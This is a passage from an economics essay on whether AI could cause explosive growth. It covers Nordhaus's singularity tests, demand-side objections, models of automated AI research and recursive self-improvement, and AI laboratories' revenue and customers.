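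The model also assumes that the elasticity never changes and that computers keep improving at the same rate for no stated reason. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) replaces both assumptions. Firms collect data as they produce, and the data make capital more productive, which lets capital take over more of the work. Data and capital add to each other and together make output infinite in finite time, though neither can produce unlimited growth alone. This can happen even though labour and capital are poor substitutes at first, and even if additional data bring steeply diminishing returns. A low elasticity measured today is therefore weaker evidence against a singularity than it would be in Nordhaus's model.

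### Nordhaus's tests

Economists can compare the supply-side model's predictions with published statistics. Nordhaus first did this in 2015, and the results here come from his revised 2017 draft.

| Prediction | American evidence in the 2017 draft | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The elasticity between labour and capital is above one | Estimates of 0.66 to 1.12 for 1948–2014 | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth rises | Peak in the 1950s, then 1.0% a year in 2000–14 | Negative |
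| Capital's share of income rises | A rise of nearly half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive |
| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | A fall in the ratio of 0.2% a year in 2000–12 | Negative |
| Information capital becomes a larger part of all capital | A rise in intellectual property from 2.8% in 1960 to 6.4% in 2012 | Positive |
| Industries that use information technology show unexplained gains | No general acceleration in 1987–2014 | Negative |

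The elasticity matters most and is the hardest to measure. Nordhaus gets an estimate slightly above one if he assumes that technical progress has favoured labour and capital equally, and below one if he lets it favour one of them at a steady rate. Other economists' estimates also fall on both sides of one, from 0.7 for American manufacturing to about 1.25 in a study of many countries. The growth models behave completely differently above and below one, so we can't tell from the data which model applies.

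Nordhaus extended the two positive trends to estimate when the singularity would arrive. In his simulation, growth passed 20% a year when capital's share of income passed 80%. The American share was roughly 40% in 2015 and, rising by nearly half a percentage point a year, would reach 80% in about 2100, give or take 20 years. Information capital would take more than a century to become dominant. Its rise has also been uneven, since computers and other information-processing equipment fell from 4.5% of all capital in 1990 to 3.7% in 2012.

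The last test addresses a claim by people in Silicon Valley that statisticians miss most of the benefit of new technology. If an airline's computers have improved much more than official figures show, the airline will seem to produce more flights from the same inputs, and statisticians will record a jump in its productivity. Nordhaus found no broad pattern of such jumps.

That leaves the products consumers buy directly, such as phones, which he puts at about 2.5% of output. If statisticians understated productivity growth in these products by 10 percentage points a year, total productivity growth would be understated by 0.25 points, ten times the 0.025 points he gives when arguing that the error would be small. An error of 0.25 points is large when total productivity is growing by only 1.0% a year, though adding it would still leave growth below its 1950s peak.

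Hanson thought the evidence was even worse for the model. In *Failed Singularity Model*, a comment on the 2015 version, he noted that four of the six predictions had the wrong sign and that the best estimates of the elasticity were below one. He also said other economic models of a singularity were possible, and asked whether anyone could find a simple one that fitted the data better.

Nordhaus's 2021 article keeps the same mechanism as the 2017 draft but is more cautious about the result. The draft concludes that "the Singularity is not near." The published introduction, reprinted in *Professor Nordhaus* (2024), calls this conclusion tentative and offers the tests as a source of early warning.

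### Newer figures and late warnings

Several of these indicators have since moved in the direction the model predicts. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics put labour's share of income in the business sector outside farming at 53.8% in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since its records began in 1947. That leaves about 46% for capital and other income. If that share rose by nearly half a point a year, it would still take about 70 years to reach 80%. Nordhaus warns that the reasons for the rise in capital's share are unclear and that housing or mismeasurement may explain much of it, so the trend may have little to do with computers.

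Productivity has improved somewhat. According to the Bureau, total factor productivity rose by about 1.3% in 2024. Output per hour grew at an annual rate of almost 5% in the third quarter of 2025, but it had fallen in the first quarter, and quarterly figures are a poor guide to the trend. Even several good years would not be strong evidence of a lasting change. Output per hour grew by around 3% a year from the mid-1990s to 2004, as firms adopted computers and the internet, but growth then slowed down again.

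The clearest change is in investment. The economist Jason Furman calculated that information-processing equipment and software made up only 4% of American output in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92% of its growth, largely because of data centres. This exaggerates AI's contribution, because much of the equipment was imported and imports don't count towards American output. Furman also noted that, without the boom, interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower and other industries would have invested more.

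A boom of this kind should affect Nordhaus's measures of capital before it affects productivity, because a company has to build a data centre before using it. But even these measures will change slowly. If all capital is worth three years' output, spending an additional 1% of output on information capital each year raises its share of total capital by at most a third of a percentage point a year.

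This slowness is the main weakness of the tests. They describe the economy of the recent past, and they could remain negative until shortly before growth took off. Whether that is likely depends on how a singularity would begin.

If machines replace labour gradually, as in Nordhaus's simulation, there will be decades of warning. In the table above, capital's share rises by 13 points in the first 20 years, long before growth becomes extraordinary. But a forecaster in year 20 who extended this trend in a straight line would expect capital's share to reach 80% in another 54 years, while in the model it takes only about 37.

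If machines suddenly become able to do without people, there might be almost no warning. Nordhaus gives the example of airline pilots. Going from two pilots per flight to one doubles the number of flights per pilot, but going from one to none means that the supply of pilots no longer limits the number of flights. Statistics covering only the first change would show an ordinary gain in productivity. The same could be true of research or office work in which AI does most of a job but still needs a person to finish it.

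The tests are therefore good evidence that computers had not begun to take over the economy by the mid-2010s, and newer figures suggest that they still had not by 2025. The tests are much weaker evidence about machines that do not yet exist. Positive results call for the same caution, since an investment boom may end because investors overestimated their returns.

### Automation and its customers

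Nordhaus's model assumes somebody will buy everything the economy can produce. Martin Ford, a software entrepreneur, disputed this in *The Lights in the Tunnel* (2009). He argued that the workers who lose their jobs to machines are also the people who buy mass-market goods, so an economy that automates most work must eventually decline.

In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas illustrates the idea with an island where 100 workers catch fish and pick coconuts for 10 owners. Each owner wants only ten fish and ten coconuts a day. If machines take over the fishing, the workers can all pick coconuts, and their wages buy more fish because fish are cheaper. If machines then pick the coconuts too, the workers earn nothing. The machines could produce 10,000 items a day, but the owners want only 200.

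Imas also offers a model in which firms produce only what people will buy:

Y = B/(1 − m)

Output is B/(1 − m), where B is basic spending that does not depend on income and m is the share of each additional dollar of income that people spend. Suppose workers spend 90 cents of each additional dollar and owners spend 20 cents. If labour receives 60% of income, m is 0.62, and with B at 38, output is 100. Suppose AI then cuts labour's share to 5% and prices by 30%. m falls to 0.235, while lower prices raise B only to 40, because people already have most of what they want. Output falls to about 52, although the economy could produce far more than before.

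This result depends heavily on people having as much as they want. If cheaper goods and new products doubled B instead of raising it by 5%, output would fall by less than 1%. Imas cites lighting, whose price fell by a factor of 40,000 without people using 40,000 times as much light. But he also points out that people went on to want air conditioning, foreign holidays and video games, which earlier generations had never imagined.

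In February 2026 an essay called *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* brought Ford's argument to Wall Street. Its authors are James Van Geelen, who founded the research firm Citrini, and the AI entrepreneur Alap Shah (Brady 2026). The essay is written as a memo from June 2028, by which time American share prices have fallen by 38% and unemployment has reached 10.2% (Lichtenberg 2026). As Fortune (2026) describes it, companies lay off office workers, who then spend less, so companies use more AI to cut costs and lay off more people. AI meanwhile creates "ghost GDP", output that counts in the national accounts but never reaches consumers, because "machines spend zero dollars on discretionary goods".

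The part about ghost GDP is hard to defend. In national accounts, total spending equals total output, apart from measurement errors. If output keeps rising while workers buy less, then owners, businesses, governments or foreigners must be buying more, or unsold goods must be piling up. Firms will not stockpile unsold goods for long, so either someone replaces the workers' spending, or output falls and there is no ghost GDP.

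*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) explains why companies might keep automating even if they could all see the danger. If one of ten similar firms replaces a worker, it saves $10,000 a year, but the worker then buys less, which costs the ten firms a total of $30,000 in profit. The firm that automates bears only $3,000 of that loss, so it comes out $7,000 ahead. If all ten firms do the same, each saves $10,000 and loses $30,000. An agreement not to automate wouldn't solve the problem, because each firm would gain by breaking it. The paper proposes a tax on automation equal to the loss a firm imposes on others, $27,000 in this example, with the revenue spent on retraining.

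The trap exists only if nothing replaces the workers' lost income as a source of demand. Money a firm saves on wages goes to customers through lower prices or to owners through profits, and owners can spend or invest it. A company that builds a power station creates demand for steel and cement, just as a family does when it builds a house.

Imas accepts that investment could fill the gap but doubts that it would do so automatically. In his example, investment would have to rise from 15% of output to more than 50% to keep output from falling. Interest rates would need to drop far enough to make all that investment worthwhile. If they couldn't, output would fall to about 37.

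Whether owners would invest on that scale depends on what they expected to earn. In Nordhaus's equations, output per unit of capital keeps rising as automation proceeds, so investment becomes more attractive. (Elsewhere in the draft he says the return on capital would fall to zero, which does not follow from them.) On Imas's island, another fishing machine is worth nothing because nobody wants more fish. Ford's argument therefore requires machines that can do nearly all work but cannot make anything new that rich people would pay for. This seems unlikely if the machines are also good at inventing things.

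Wages may also fall less than Ford expected. If machines do most jobs but people prefer human carers, teachers or musicians, the Baumol effect draws spending and workers towards those services. This slows growth, but workers still have incomes to spend.

Low wages could instead hurt growth by reducing saving. Imas describes a model by Seth Benzell and colleagues in which young people save part of their wages for retirement, and these savings fund the economy's capital. As software becomes more durable, companies need fewer programmers, wages fall, and the young save less. In one simulation, national income first rises by 7.8% and then falls to 4.2% below its starting level, while the capital stock shrinks by 65%. With a much higher saving rate, the same technology makes people permanently better off.

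Benzell's mechanism cannot easily operate together with Ford's, because Ford's moves income to owners who save too much and Benzell's moves it to older people who spend too much. An economist would need to know how much the owners of machines save and spend before predicting either outcome.

Imas, who notes that he is not a macroeconomist, thinks automation is unlikely to shrink the economy. That would require almost complete automation, people with nothing left to buy and a government that did nothing. But he expects weak demand to slow growth, which has made him more doubtful that growth will be explosive. His preferred remedy is a public investment fund that pays dividends to every citizen, like the one Alaska funded with oil money. People could not sell their stake, so they would still have an income if machines took over their jobs.

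## Would automating AI research be enough for explosive growth?

Nordhaus assumed that computers would keep improving by 10% a year, but that rate could rise if AI systems took over the research that improves AI. Some economists think this could be enough to start explosive growth, even if progress were confined to one narrow field at first. Medicine, construction and energy might hardly be improving when AI research became automated, but companies could then set millions of automated researchers to work on those fields.

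Two models from 2026 disagree about how quickly automation would lead to explosive growth. In a simulation by Davidson and colleagues, full automation of software research, with a little automation elsewhere, leads to a singularity within six years. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, find that growth would accelerate very slowly, and that an explosion would take about 40 years even if machines throughout the economy improved as fast as computers have.

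### How much research AI would have to do

The economy in Davidson and colleagues' model has four sectors. One produces goods and services, and the others do research on AI software, on computer hardware and on technology in general. People do some of the tasks in each sector and AI does the rest. How much work AI can do depends on effective computing power, which is the number of chips multiplied by their quality and by the efficiency of the software. Growth is explosive if

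f<sub>Y</sub> + f<sub>S</sub>/β<sub>S</sub> + f<sub>H</sub>/β<sub>H</sub> + f<sub>A</sub>/((1 − α)β<sub>A</sub>) > 1

Each f is the share of tasks that AI does in one area: production (f<sub>Y</sub>), software research (f<sub>S</sub>), hardware research (f<sub>H</sub>) or general research (f<sub>A</sub>). Each β is the strength of diminishing returns in one kind of research, as in the one-equation model. The symbol α is the share of income that goes to ordinary capital such as buildings and machinery.

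Each of the four terms represents a way that more computing power leads to still more. AI that does software research makes software more efficient, and AI that does hardware research makes chips better. AI that produces goods raises output, which pays for more chips. General research also raises output, and some of the extra output goes into buildings and machinery that raise it again, which is why the last term is divided by 1 − α. If the terms add up to more than 1, a 1% gain in computing power eventually causes a further gain of more than 1%, and growth speeds up.

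The economists set β<sub>S</sub> at 1, β<sub>H</sub> at 0.2 and β<sub>A</sub> at 3.1. The last two are close to what Bloom and his co-authors' data imply for chips and the American economy. The table uses these values and assumes α is one third.

| Tasks that AI does | Calculation | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| All software research | 1/1 | 1 |
| 20% of hardware research | 0.2/0.2 | 1 |
| All general research | 1/(0.67 × 3.1) | 0.48 |
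| All software research and 5% of tasks in the other three sectors | 1 + 0.25 + 0.05 + 0.02 | 1.32 |
| 14% of tasks in every sector | 0.14 + 0.14 + 0.70 + 0.07 | 1.05 |

Automating software research alone only reaches the threshold for explosive growth. Doubling the software's efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers, but with β<sub>S</sub> at 1 the next doubling takes twice as much research, so the growth rate stays constant. Any further source of computing power will make growth accelerate.

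Hardware research needs much less automation because its returns diminish slowly. Doubling the quality of chips makes the next doubling only about 15% harder. If AI does 20% of the tasks in hardware research, doubling computing power raises research effort by about 15%, which again just reaches the threshold. Anything above 20% crosses it. At the other extreme, automating all of general research would not be enough by itself.

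In the simulation that reaches a singularity within six years, AI does all the software research and 5% of the tasks elsewhere. Most of the sum's margin above 1 comes from hardware, which is a reason for caution. In the model, better chip designs become better chips much more smoothly than they do in factories, as Ord's point about slow generation times in chipmaking suggests. The value of β<sub>S</sub> is also much less certain than the value for chips, but the result does not require it to be exactly 1, since with 5% automation elsewhere the sum stays above 1 until β<sub>S</sub> reaches about 1.5.

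The six years also begin when AI can already do all the software research, and the condition does not predict when that will be.

### Unlimited software and a slightly richer economy

Jones and Tonetti, both at Stanford, start instead with the tasks that computers have not taken over. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that a desktop computer now has about 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times more productive. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but somebody still has to decide which matrix to invert. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes his example of the space shuttle Challenger, which was lost in 1986 because of one faulty rubber seal.

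In their model, every task in the economy is a weak link, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is 0.3. Suppose that machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of GDP, and that nothing else changes. GDP is then multiplied by

(1/(1 − s))<sup>σ/(1−σ)</sup>

Software makes up about 2% of American GDP. If σ is 0.5, the exponent is 1, and unlimited software multiplies GDP by 1/0.98, making the country about 2% richer. The next table adds the economists' more ambitious example, in which AI becomes infinitely good at all cognitive work. They assume cognitive work is half of what people are paid to do, or about a third of GDP.

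| σ | Gain from unlimited software | Gain from unlimited cognitive work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 240% |
| 1 | infinite | infinite |

The 2% share is probably too low, because it is based on software publishers' sales, while banks and car makers write a great deal of software for themselves. But raising the share to 5% would raise the gain only to about 5% when σ is 0.5. A more serious limitation is that the example keeps the list of tasks fixed. Unlimited software would be far more valuable if it also took over work that people do now, such as handling insurance claims or designing chips.

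Jones and Tonetti find that automating new tasks in this way has been the main source of growth. A firm replaces a worker with a machine when the two cost the same, so the switch saves nothing. The gain comes later, because machines keep improving at the task while people doing it by hand hardly do. For example, a graduate today is probably not much better at inverting a matrix by hand than one in 1950.

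To measure the extent of automation, the economists asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how much of each task machines did in each decade. In American private business, the estimated share rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023. On average, machines took over about 1.7% of the tasks people still did each year. The economists calculated that machines' productivity at their tasks grew at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's productivity at theirs.

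They then calculated what would have happened if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but existing machines had still improved as quickly as they did. At least 87% of the growth in total factor productivity up to 2023 would have disappeared. Rapid progress at a fixed set of tasks would have had less and less effect on overall productivity, as the Baumol effect predicts. In reality, growth continued because machines kept spreading to tasks that had been holding it back.

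The 87% is sensitive to the assumptions. It falls to 57% if σ is 0.1 and exceeds 100% if σ is 0.5, meaning productivity would have fallen. If the true pace of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, the gap between machines and people shrinks from 3.6 points to 0.1, and most of the finding disappears. Jones and Tonetti call this their "heroic measurement" and plan to repeat it. It is hard to know what records a language model could use to estimate how much of a shop's work machines did in 1957.

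These figures come from their March 2026 draft, which warns that the numbers may change, and they have. The February abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), put the gap between machines and people at 5 points or more, compared with 3 in the March abstract. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk that month, attributes around half of past growth to automation. By July, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), Jones was using an elasticity of 0.2. At that value, unlimited software would add only 0.5% to GDP and unlimited cognitive work about 11%.

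### Two futures for automation

In the second half of the paper, automation speeds itself up. New ideas make machines better, so firms automate more tasks. This raises output, some of which funds research that produces more ideas. Jones and Tonetti simulate this process from 2020 in two versions. In one, machines improve at the pace typical of private business since 1950, and in the other, machines everywhere improve at the pace of the computer industry.

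| | Machines improve as in private business | Machines improve as in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Lead of machines over people in yearly productivity growth | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Growth in income per person at the start | 2% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% in 2075 | 9.6% in 2040 |
| If machines can eventually do every task | explosion, but not for at least 75 years | infinite income before 2060 |
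| If people must always do 3% of tasks | growth finally falls to 0.5% | growth finally falls to 0.5% |

In the private-business version, income per person in 2060 is only 13% higher than it would be at the present growth rate. The computer version starts from growth of 4.2% a year, about twice the actual rate, so 2060 is too early a date even if the model is otherwise right. Bayesian Investor reports that growth reaches 13% by 2040 in the later version's fast case.

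Whether growth explodes depends on how quickly machines take over the remaining human tasks. Let x be the percentage of those tasks that they take over each year. If people would never quite run out of tasks, then growth explodes roughly when

0.5% + x/(1 − σ) > 3%

The 0.5% is how fast people improve at their own tasks, and the 3% is the initial growth rate of total output. Dividing x by 1 − σ accounts for people who lose one task to a machine being able to concentrate on their remaining tasks. With σ at 0.3, growth explodes if x is above about 1.75% a year. The measured rates are 1.7% for private business and about 4% for computers.

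The cautious scenario therefore narrowly misses an explosion, by much less than the likely error in ChatGPT's estimates. Growth eventually reaches 19% a year if population keeps growing by 1%, but this takes centuries. In this model, weak links delay very fast growth for a long time but prevent it only if some are permanent. The economists' examples of tasks that people may still do for decades include calming a patient with dementia through the night and rewiring an old building.

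Even when growth does explode, weak links delay it. Starting from the same point, an economy would become infinite in about 23 years in a simple equation without weak links, compared with around 40 years in the simulation.

### Why the models disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the elasticity between tasks. The condition in Davidson and colleagues' model adds up shares of tasks, which works when the elasticity is 1. At that value, tasks that people still do slow growth without capping it, but at 0.3 they cap it. Jones and Tonetti cite a study by Alwyn Young (2025) that found an elasticity of 0.4 to 0.5 between capital and labour, lower than any of Nordhaus's estimates. Once firms can switch tasks between capital and labour, however, the elasticity between those two differs from the elasticity between tasks, so these estimates don't settle the disagreement.

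The two papers also count automation differently. The 81% of tasks that machines already do includes work done by tractors and conveyor belts, which improve slowly. The 14% counts only tasks done by AI, which improves whenever software or chips do. This is why AI doing 14% of tasks could cause an explosion even though machines already do 81% of them.

Davidson and colleagues report that bottlenecks do not overturn their result if automation advances fast enough. Jones and Tonetti's algebra helps show how fast that would be. Suppose σ is 0.3 in software research, AI has unlimited capacity to do 90% of the tasks, and all the human researchers move to the other 10%. Research output then rises about 27-fold compared with people doing everything. After that jump, progress would slow again unless AI kept taking over parts of the last 10%.

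With a fixed number of human researchers, research effort in this example grows at x/(1 − σ) a year. For progress to speed up, effort must grow faster than β times the current rate of improvement. AI software has recently been about tripling in efficiency each year, a continuous growth rate of 110%. If β is 1, the tasks left to people would have to shrink by half about every 11 months. At the pace Jones and Tonetti measured for the computer industry, halving them takes about 17 years.

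This is much faster than any past automation, but AI might achieve it, because one new model can take over many tasks at once. Clark (2026) notes in *Automating AI Research* that in 2022 AI systems could do tasks that take a person about 30 seconds, and by early 2026 they could do tasks that take about 12 hours. He argues that much of an AI researcher's work consists of tasks that take a few hours. Clark co-founded the AI company Anthropic, so he has a stake in the subject. The systems also complete tasks of these lengths only about half the time, which may not be good enough for a researcher who has to rely on every step. Even a steady halving would eventually produce only steady growth. Explosive growth requires the halvings to keep getting faster, or no tasks to be left for humans.

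The models also treat physical inputs differently. In Davidson and colleagues' model, extra output pays for more chips, and hardware research improves them. Jones and Tonetti use a single kind of capital, so better robots and better chips come from the same stock of ideas. In their model, physical work that only people can do holds the economy back. Neither model includes a fixed supply of land or energy, so both overestimate growth at its most extreme.

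### Objections to both models

Jones and Tonetti list their rivals' work among several papers that "highlight theoretical possibilities", whereas Jones and Tonetti tried to measure automation in real industries. They also cite Benjamin Jones (2025), who argues that bottlenecks may limit AI's effect on growth even when it automates research. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) cites a report for Epoch AI in which Phil Trammell argues that a singularity could be delayed even after AI takes over research, because only so much of the work can be done in parallel. For example, a laboratory with a million automated researchers still has to wait for one experiment to finish before it can plan the next.

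Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, argues that nothing in Jones and Tonetti's model is specific to AI. The model treats all ideas as one stock, so it leaves out the feedback loop that worries or excites AI researchers, in which better AI makes AI research in particular more productive. Companies also cannot buy digital workers as a separate kind of labour, although such workers could relieve the labour shortage that slows growth in the model. And it bases the strength of diminishing returns on the past, even though AI may make it easier for scientists to find and combine earlier work.

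Of Coey's objections, the most relevant to the dispute about direction is that inventors in the model cannot aim at bottlenecks. Each new idea improves machines at every task in a fixed pattern. In the model of the cotton industry, by contrast, lagging technologies attract inventors. With σ at 0.3, if one task had half as many designs as another, a new design for it would be worth about ten times as much. That incentive should speed up automation of the tasks that hold growth back.

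However, inventors have always had that incentive, so its effects are already part of the 1.7% a year that Jones and Tonetti measured. AI may change the supply of inventors. If it made research cheap, companies could afford to work on weak links that had never been worth the cost.

Bayesian Investor disagrees with Jones and Tonetti more about robots than about economics. The blogger expects robots to match a typical person at general physical work by about 2030, and growth to reach at least 30% by 2040. The elasticity would then matter much less, because the remaining weak links would mostly be things like energy. The blogger also notes that the paper's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from recent AI. However, the prediction about robots extends a trend in computer tasks to physical ones, and the history of technology gives little reason to expect the two to advance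 together.

### Measuring the loop

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct attempt to measure whether AI is already speeding up its own development. It examines whether AI progress would accelerate even if laboratories hired no more people and bought no more computers. This "self-sustaining acceleration" requires the product of three numbers to exceed 1.

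The first is the return to research. Cunningham and colleagues define algorithmic efficiency by how little computing power it takes to train a model of a given ability. Efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so have the staff and computers used to improve it. Each doubling of efficiency has therefore taken about a doubling of research effort, which gives a return of 1. β<sub>S</sub> is also 1 in the other model, but the two papers are not fully independent because Basil Halperin worked on both.

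Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests of AI systems. This corresponds to a value of 6.5 for the effect of efficiency on capability in the formula.

The last number is how much each extra point on the index raises the productivity of AI research. Since every doubling of efficiency makes the next one twice as hard, 4.5 points would have to make research twice as productive for the loop to sustain itself, or about 15% more productive per point. Cunningham and colleagues estimate from engineers' reports about AI tools that the figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared. At that rate, 4.5 points make research only about 1.5 times as productive. The three numbers multiply to about 0.6, so the loop is not strong enough to sustain itself, although the economists think it has been getting stronger.

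In the long run, a loop of 0.6 would still multiply the progress from extra people and computers by about 2.4. Growth would be much faster than without the loop, but it would not keep accelerating.

Cunningham and colleagues list other estimates that give very different results in the same formula:

| Assumption | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|
| Efficiency triples each year (their calculation) | 0.6 |
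| Efficiency grows 2.5-fold each year | 0.5 |
| Efficiency grows tenfold each year | 1.2 |
| Running AI researchers takes 10% of research spending | 0.1 to 0.2 |

The tenfold estimate covers every kind of algorithmic improvement and would put the loop above the threshold today. The last row uses a different method. If laboratories spend their research budgets sensibly, the share they spend on running AI systems as researchers indicates how much those systems contribute. Nobody outside the laboratories knows this share, and 10% is only an illustration. By this method, the loop would sustain itself only if the share were above 50%, and on the lower estimates it would not sustain itself even at 100%.

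Two of the paper's authors work at METR, which tests the abilities of AI systems. Their METR note on the July version, *Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), calls the calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and says they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### What the laboratories report

Laboratories publish figures that seem to show a much stronger effect. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, Anthropic says that its AI model Claude writes 80% of the company's code, up from less than 5% before it previewed its coding agent. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. But code is only one input to research, and more lines are not always an improvement. An engineer with an AI assistant may write long programs for experiments that nobody would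 have bothered with before.

People's own estimates of how much AI helps them are lower. Technical workers surveyed by METR said it made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic's report on its model Claude Mythos Preview gives a figure of about 4. People can easily misjudge how long a task would have taken without help. Even a correct figure would measure the whole benefit of using AI, while the formula depends on the benefit of making AI slightly better. Cunningham and colleagues would prefer an experiment that randomly assigned researchers models of different ability.

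OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. This suggests that AI's part in research is rising very quickly, but the share could still be small if it started out tiny.

In tests on research problems, AI systems generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to make a program run faster or score better, but they often fail at complicated debugging. An AI that is very good at some parts of research and poor at others may produce what Cunningham and colleagues call a "growth spurt". Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process no longer needed any computing power, training would still need half as much as before, and the spurt would end there.

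Experiments could be another bottleneck. By one estimate, OpenAI used 90% of its research computing in 2024 on experiments and 10% on the final training of its products. If each new idea needs a large experiment, automated researchers will soon have to wait for computing power. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, two of Cunningham's co-authors, had earlier tried to estimate how well extra researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power, but their results were inconclusive.

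A strong feedback loop in AI research might also stay narrow. AI could become extremely good at improving algorithms, where a computer can check the result within hours, while improving much more slowly at running a hospital or a building site. Algorithmic efficiency would then grow explosively without explosive growth in economic output. The automated researchers would be available to work on the slow sectors, as the argument for a singularity requires, but their expertise would be in algorithms.

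### Buyers in the loop

Customers matter even in the model by Davidson and colleagues, because higher output finances further research. With the values they chose, this feedback from sales adds little. When AI does all the software research and 5% of everything else, software and hardware research account for 1.25 of the total of 1.32. But if β<sub>S</sub> were 1.4, they would add up to only 0.96, and the extra chips that higher output pays for would raise the total to 1.04, just above the threshold of 1 for explosive growth. Whether growth exploded would then depend on whether people bought what AI produced.

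Cunningham and colleagues apply the same idea to a single company, treating its revenue as its output. AI laboratories' revenue has roughly tripled each year, but outside investors still fund most of their spending. Research funding therefore depends on what investors expect customers to buy. The economists cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three.

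## What is steering AI development now?

Investors in AI laboratories are betting on what customers will buy. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed its sales in the prospectus for its initial public offering. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* reports revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, fourteen times as much as a year earlier. Customers mostly pay by usage. More than 11,900 of them spent at least $100,000 each in the year to September, and the five largest accounted for about a quarter of revenue.

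Anthropic is planning for far higher sales. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, about 25 times its annualized first-half revenue. Expected demand therefore matters at least as much as present demand, as it did for the drug companies that planned around population forecasts.

### Programmers as customers

Programming is the most common use of Claude, making up 35% of use in February 2026 in a sample of one million conversations, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time*. Programmers are also moving from the chat website to the API, which companies use to connect Claude to their own software. PPC Land's *Experienced Claude users succeed 10 more and the gap is widening* reports that since August 2025 the share of computer and mathematical tasks rose by 14% in the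 API and fell by 18% on the website. Use of the website meanwhile became more varied. Its ten most common tasks made up 19% of traffic in February, down from 24% in November, according to Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026).

Programming's share of revenue can differ from its share of conversations. Suppose programming accounts for 35% of sessions, but each programming session uses five times as much computing as any other. If customers pay in proportion to the computing they use, programming brings in 73% of revenue. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that Claude Code, its programming agent, was earning $2.5 billion a year, about 18% of the company's $14 billion total. That figure excludes programmers who use Claude through other companies' tools, so programming's full share is higher.

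Claude's users are not typical, however. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025) found that only 4.2% of ChatGPT messages were about programming and more than 70% were unrelated to work. But most ChatGPT users paid nothing, and a few million programmers whose employers spend heavily on AI can attract more research than hundreds of millions of people who use it for free.

Developers train models for this market. In September 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 that it had trained further for long programming jobs. It is harder to show that demand was the reason. A computer can run a program and check whether it works, so developers can automatically reward a model for good answers. Mowery and Rosenberg's complaint applies here, because programming offers both paying customers and unusual technical opportunity.

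Mathematics helps to separate the effects of demand and automatic checking, since computers can check many of its answers but few people pay for them. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. Nursing is the opposite case. American employers pay registered nurses more in total than software developers, yet AI can do little of a nurse's physical work. Demand probably explains why laboratories spend so much on programming, while automatic checking explains why that spending has achieved so much. Nobody has yet found an event like the cotton blockade that would let researchers measure the two effects separately.

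Demand for AI can also change abruptly as the models improve. Koren, Bárány and Wohak (2026), in *The Directions of Technical Change*, model a worker who divides limited time between doing tasks and supervising an AI that produces a fixed mix of tasks. The worker uses the AI only if it is better than the worker at that mix and produces what the worker is short of.

Suppose an engineer who supervises an AI for an hour gets as much first-draft code as she could write in three. Testing holds her up, so she values an extra hour's worth of drafting at only a quarter of an hour of her own time. The AI's output is then worth 0.75 hours to her, less than the hour she spends supervising it, so she doesn't use it. If a new model produces five hours' worth of drafts, the output is worth 1.25 hours and she starts to use it. Many workers may be close to such a threshold at once, so a modest improvement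 can bring in many customers. Koren and his co-authors take the AI's mix of abilities as given, though they note that market incentives may influence it.

### Automation or assistance

Daron Acemoglu, whose model of directed technical change applies to the cotton mills, thinks market incentives are pushing AI in the wrong direction. In *The Wrong Kind of AI?* (2020), he and Pascual Restrepo argued that companies invest too much in replacing workers and too little in tools that would give workers new tasks. For example, software could help teachers adapt lessons to each pupil, or help nurses make more diagnoses themselves.

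Their argument depends on a gap between what an employer pays a worker and what her time is worth elsewhere. Suppose a company pays her $30 an hour, her next-best job would pay $20, and software can do the same work for $25. The company saves $5 an hour by replacing her. But the economy spends $25 on software to free an hour that produces only $20 in another job, so it loses $5. If the software cost $10, both the company and the economy would gain. The problem is therefore worst with mediocre automation, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call "so-so" technology.

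Taxes widen the gap. Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated in 2020 that the United States taxed labour at an effective rate of at least 25%, and equipment and software at about 5%. Acemoglu and Restrepo also blame the outlook of large technology companies, whose engineers tend to see removing people from a process as progress.

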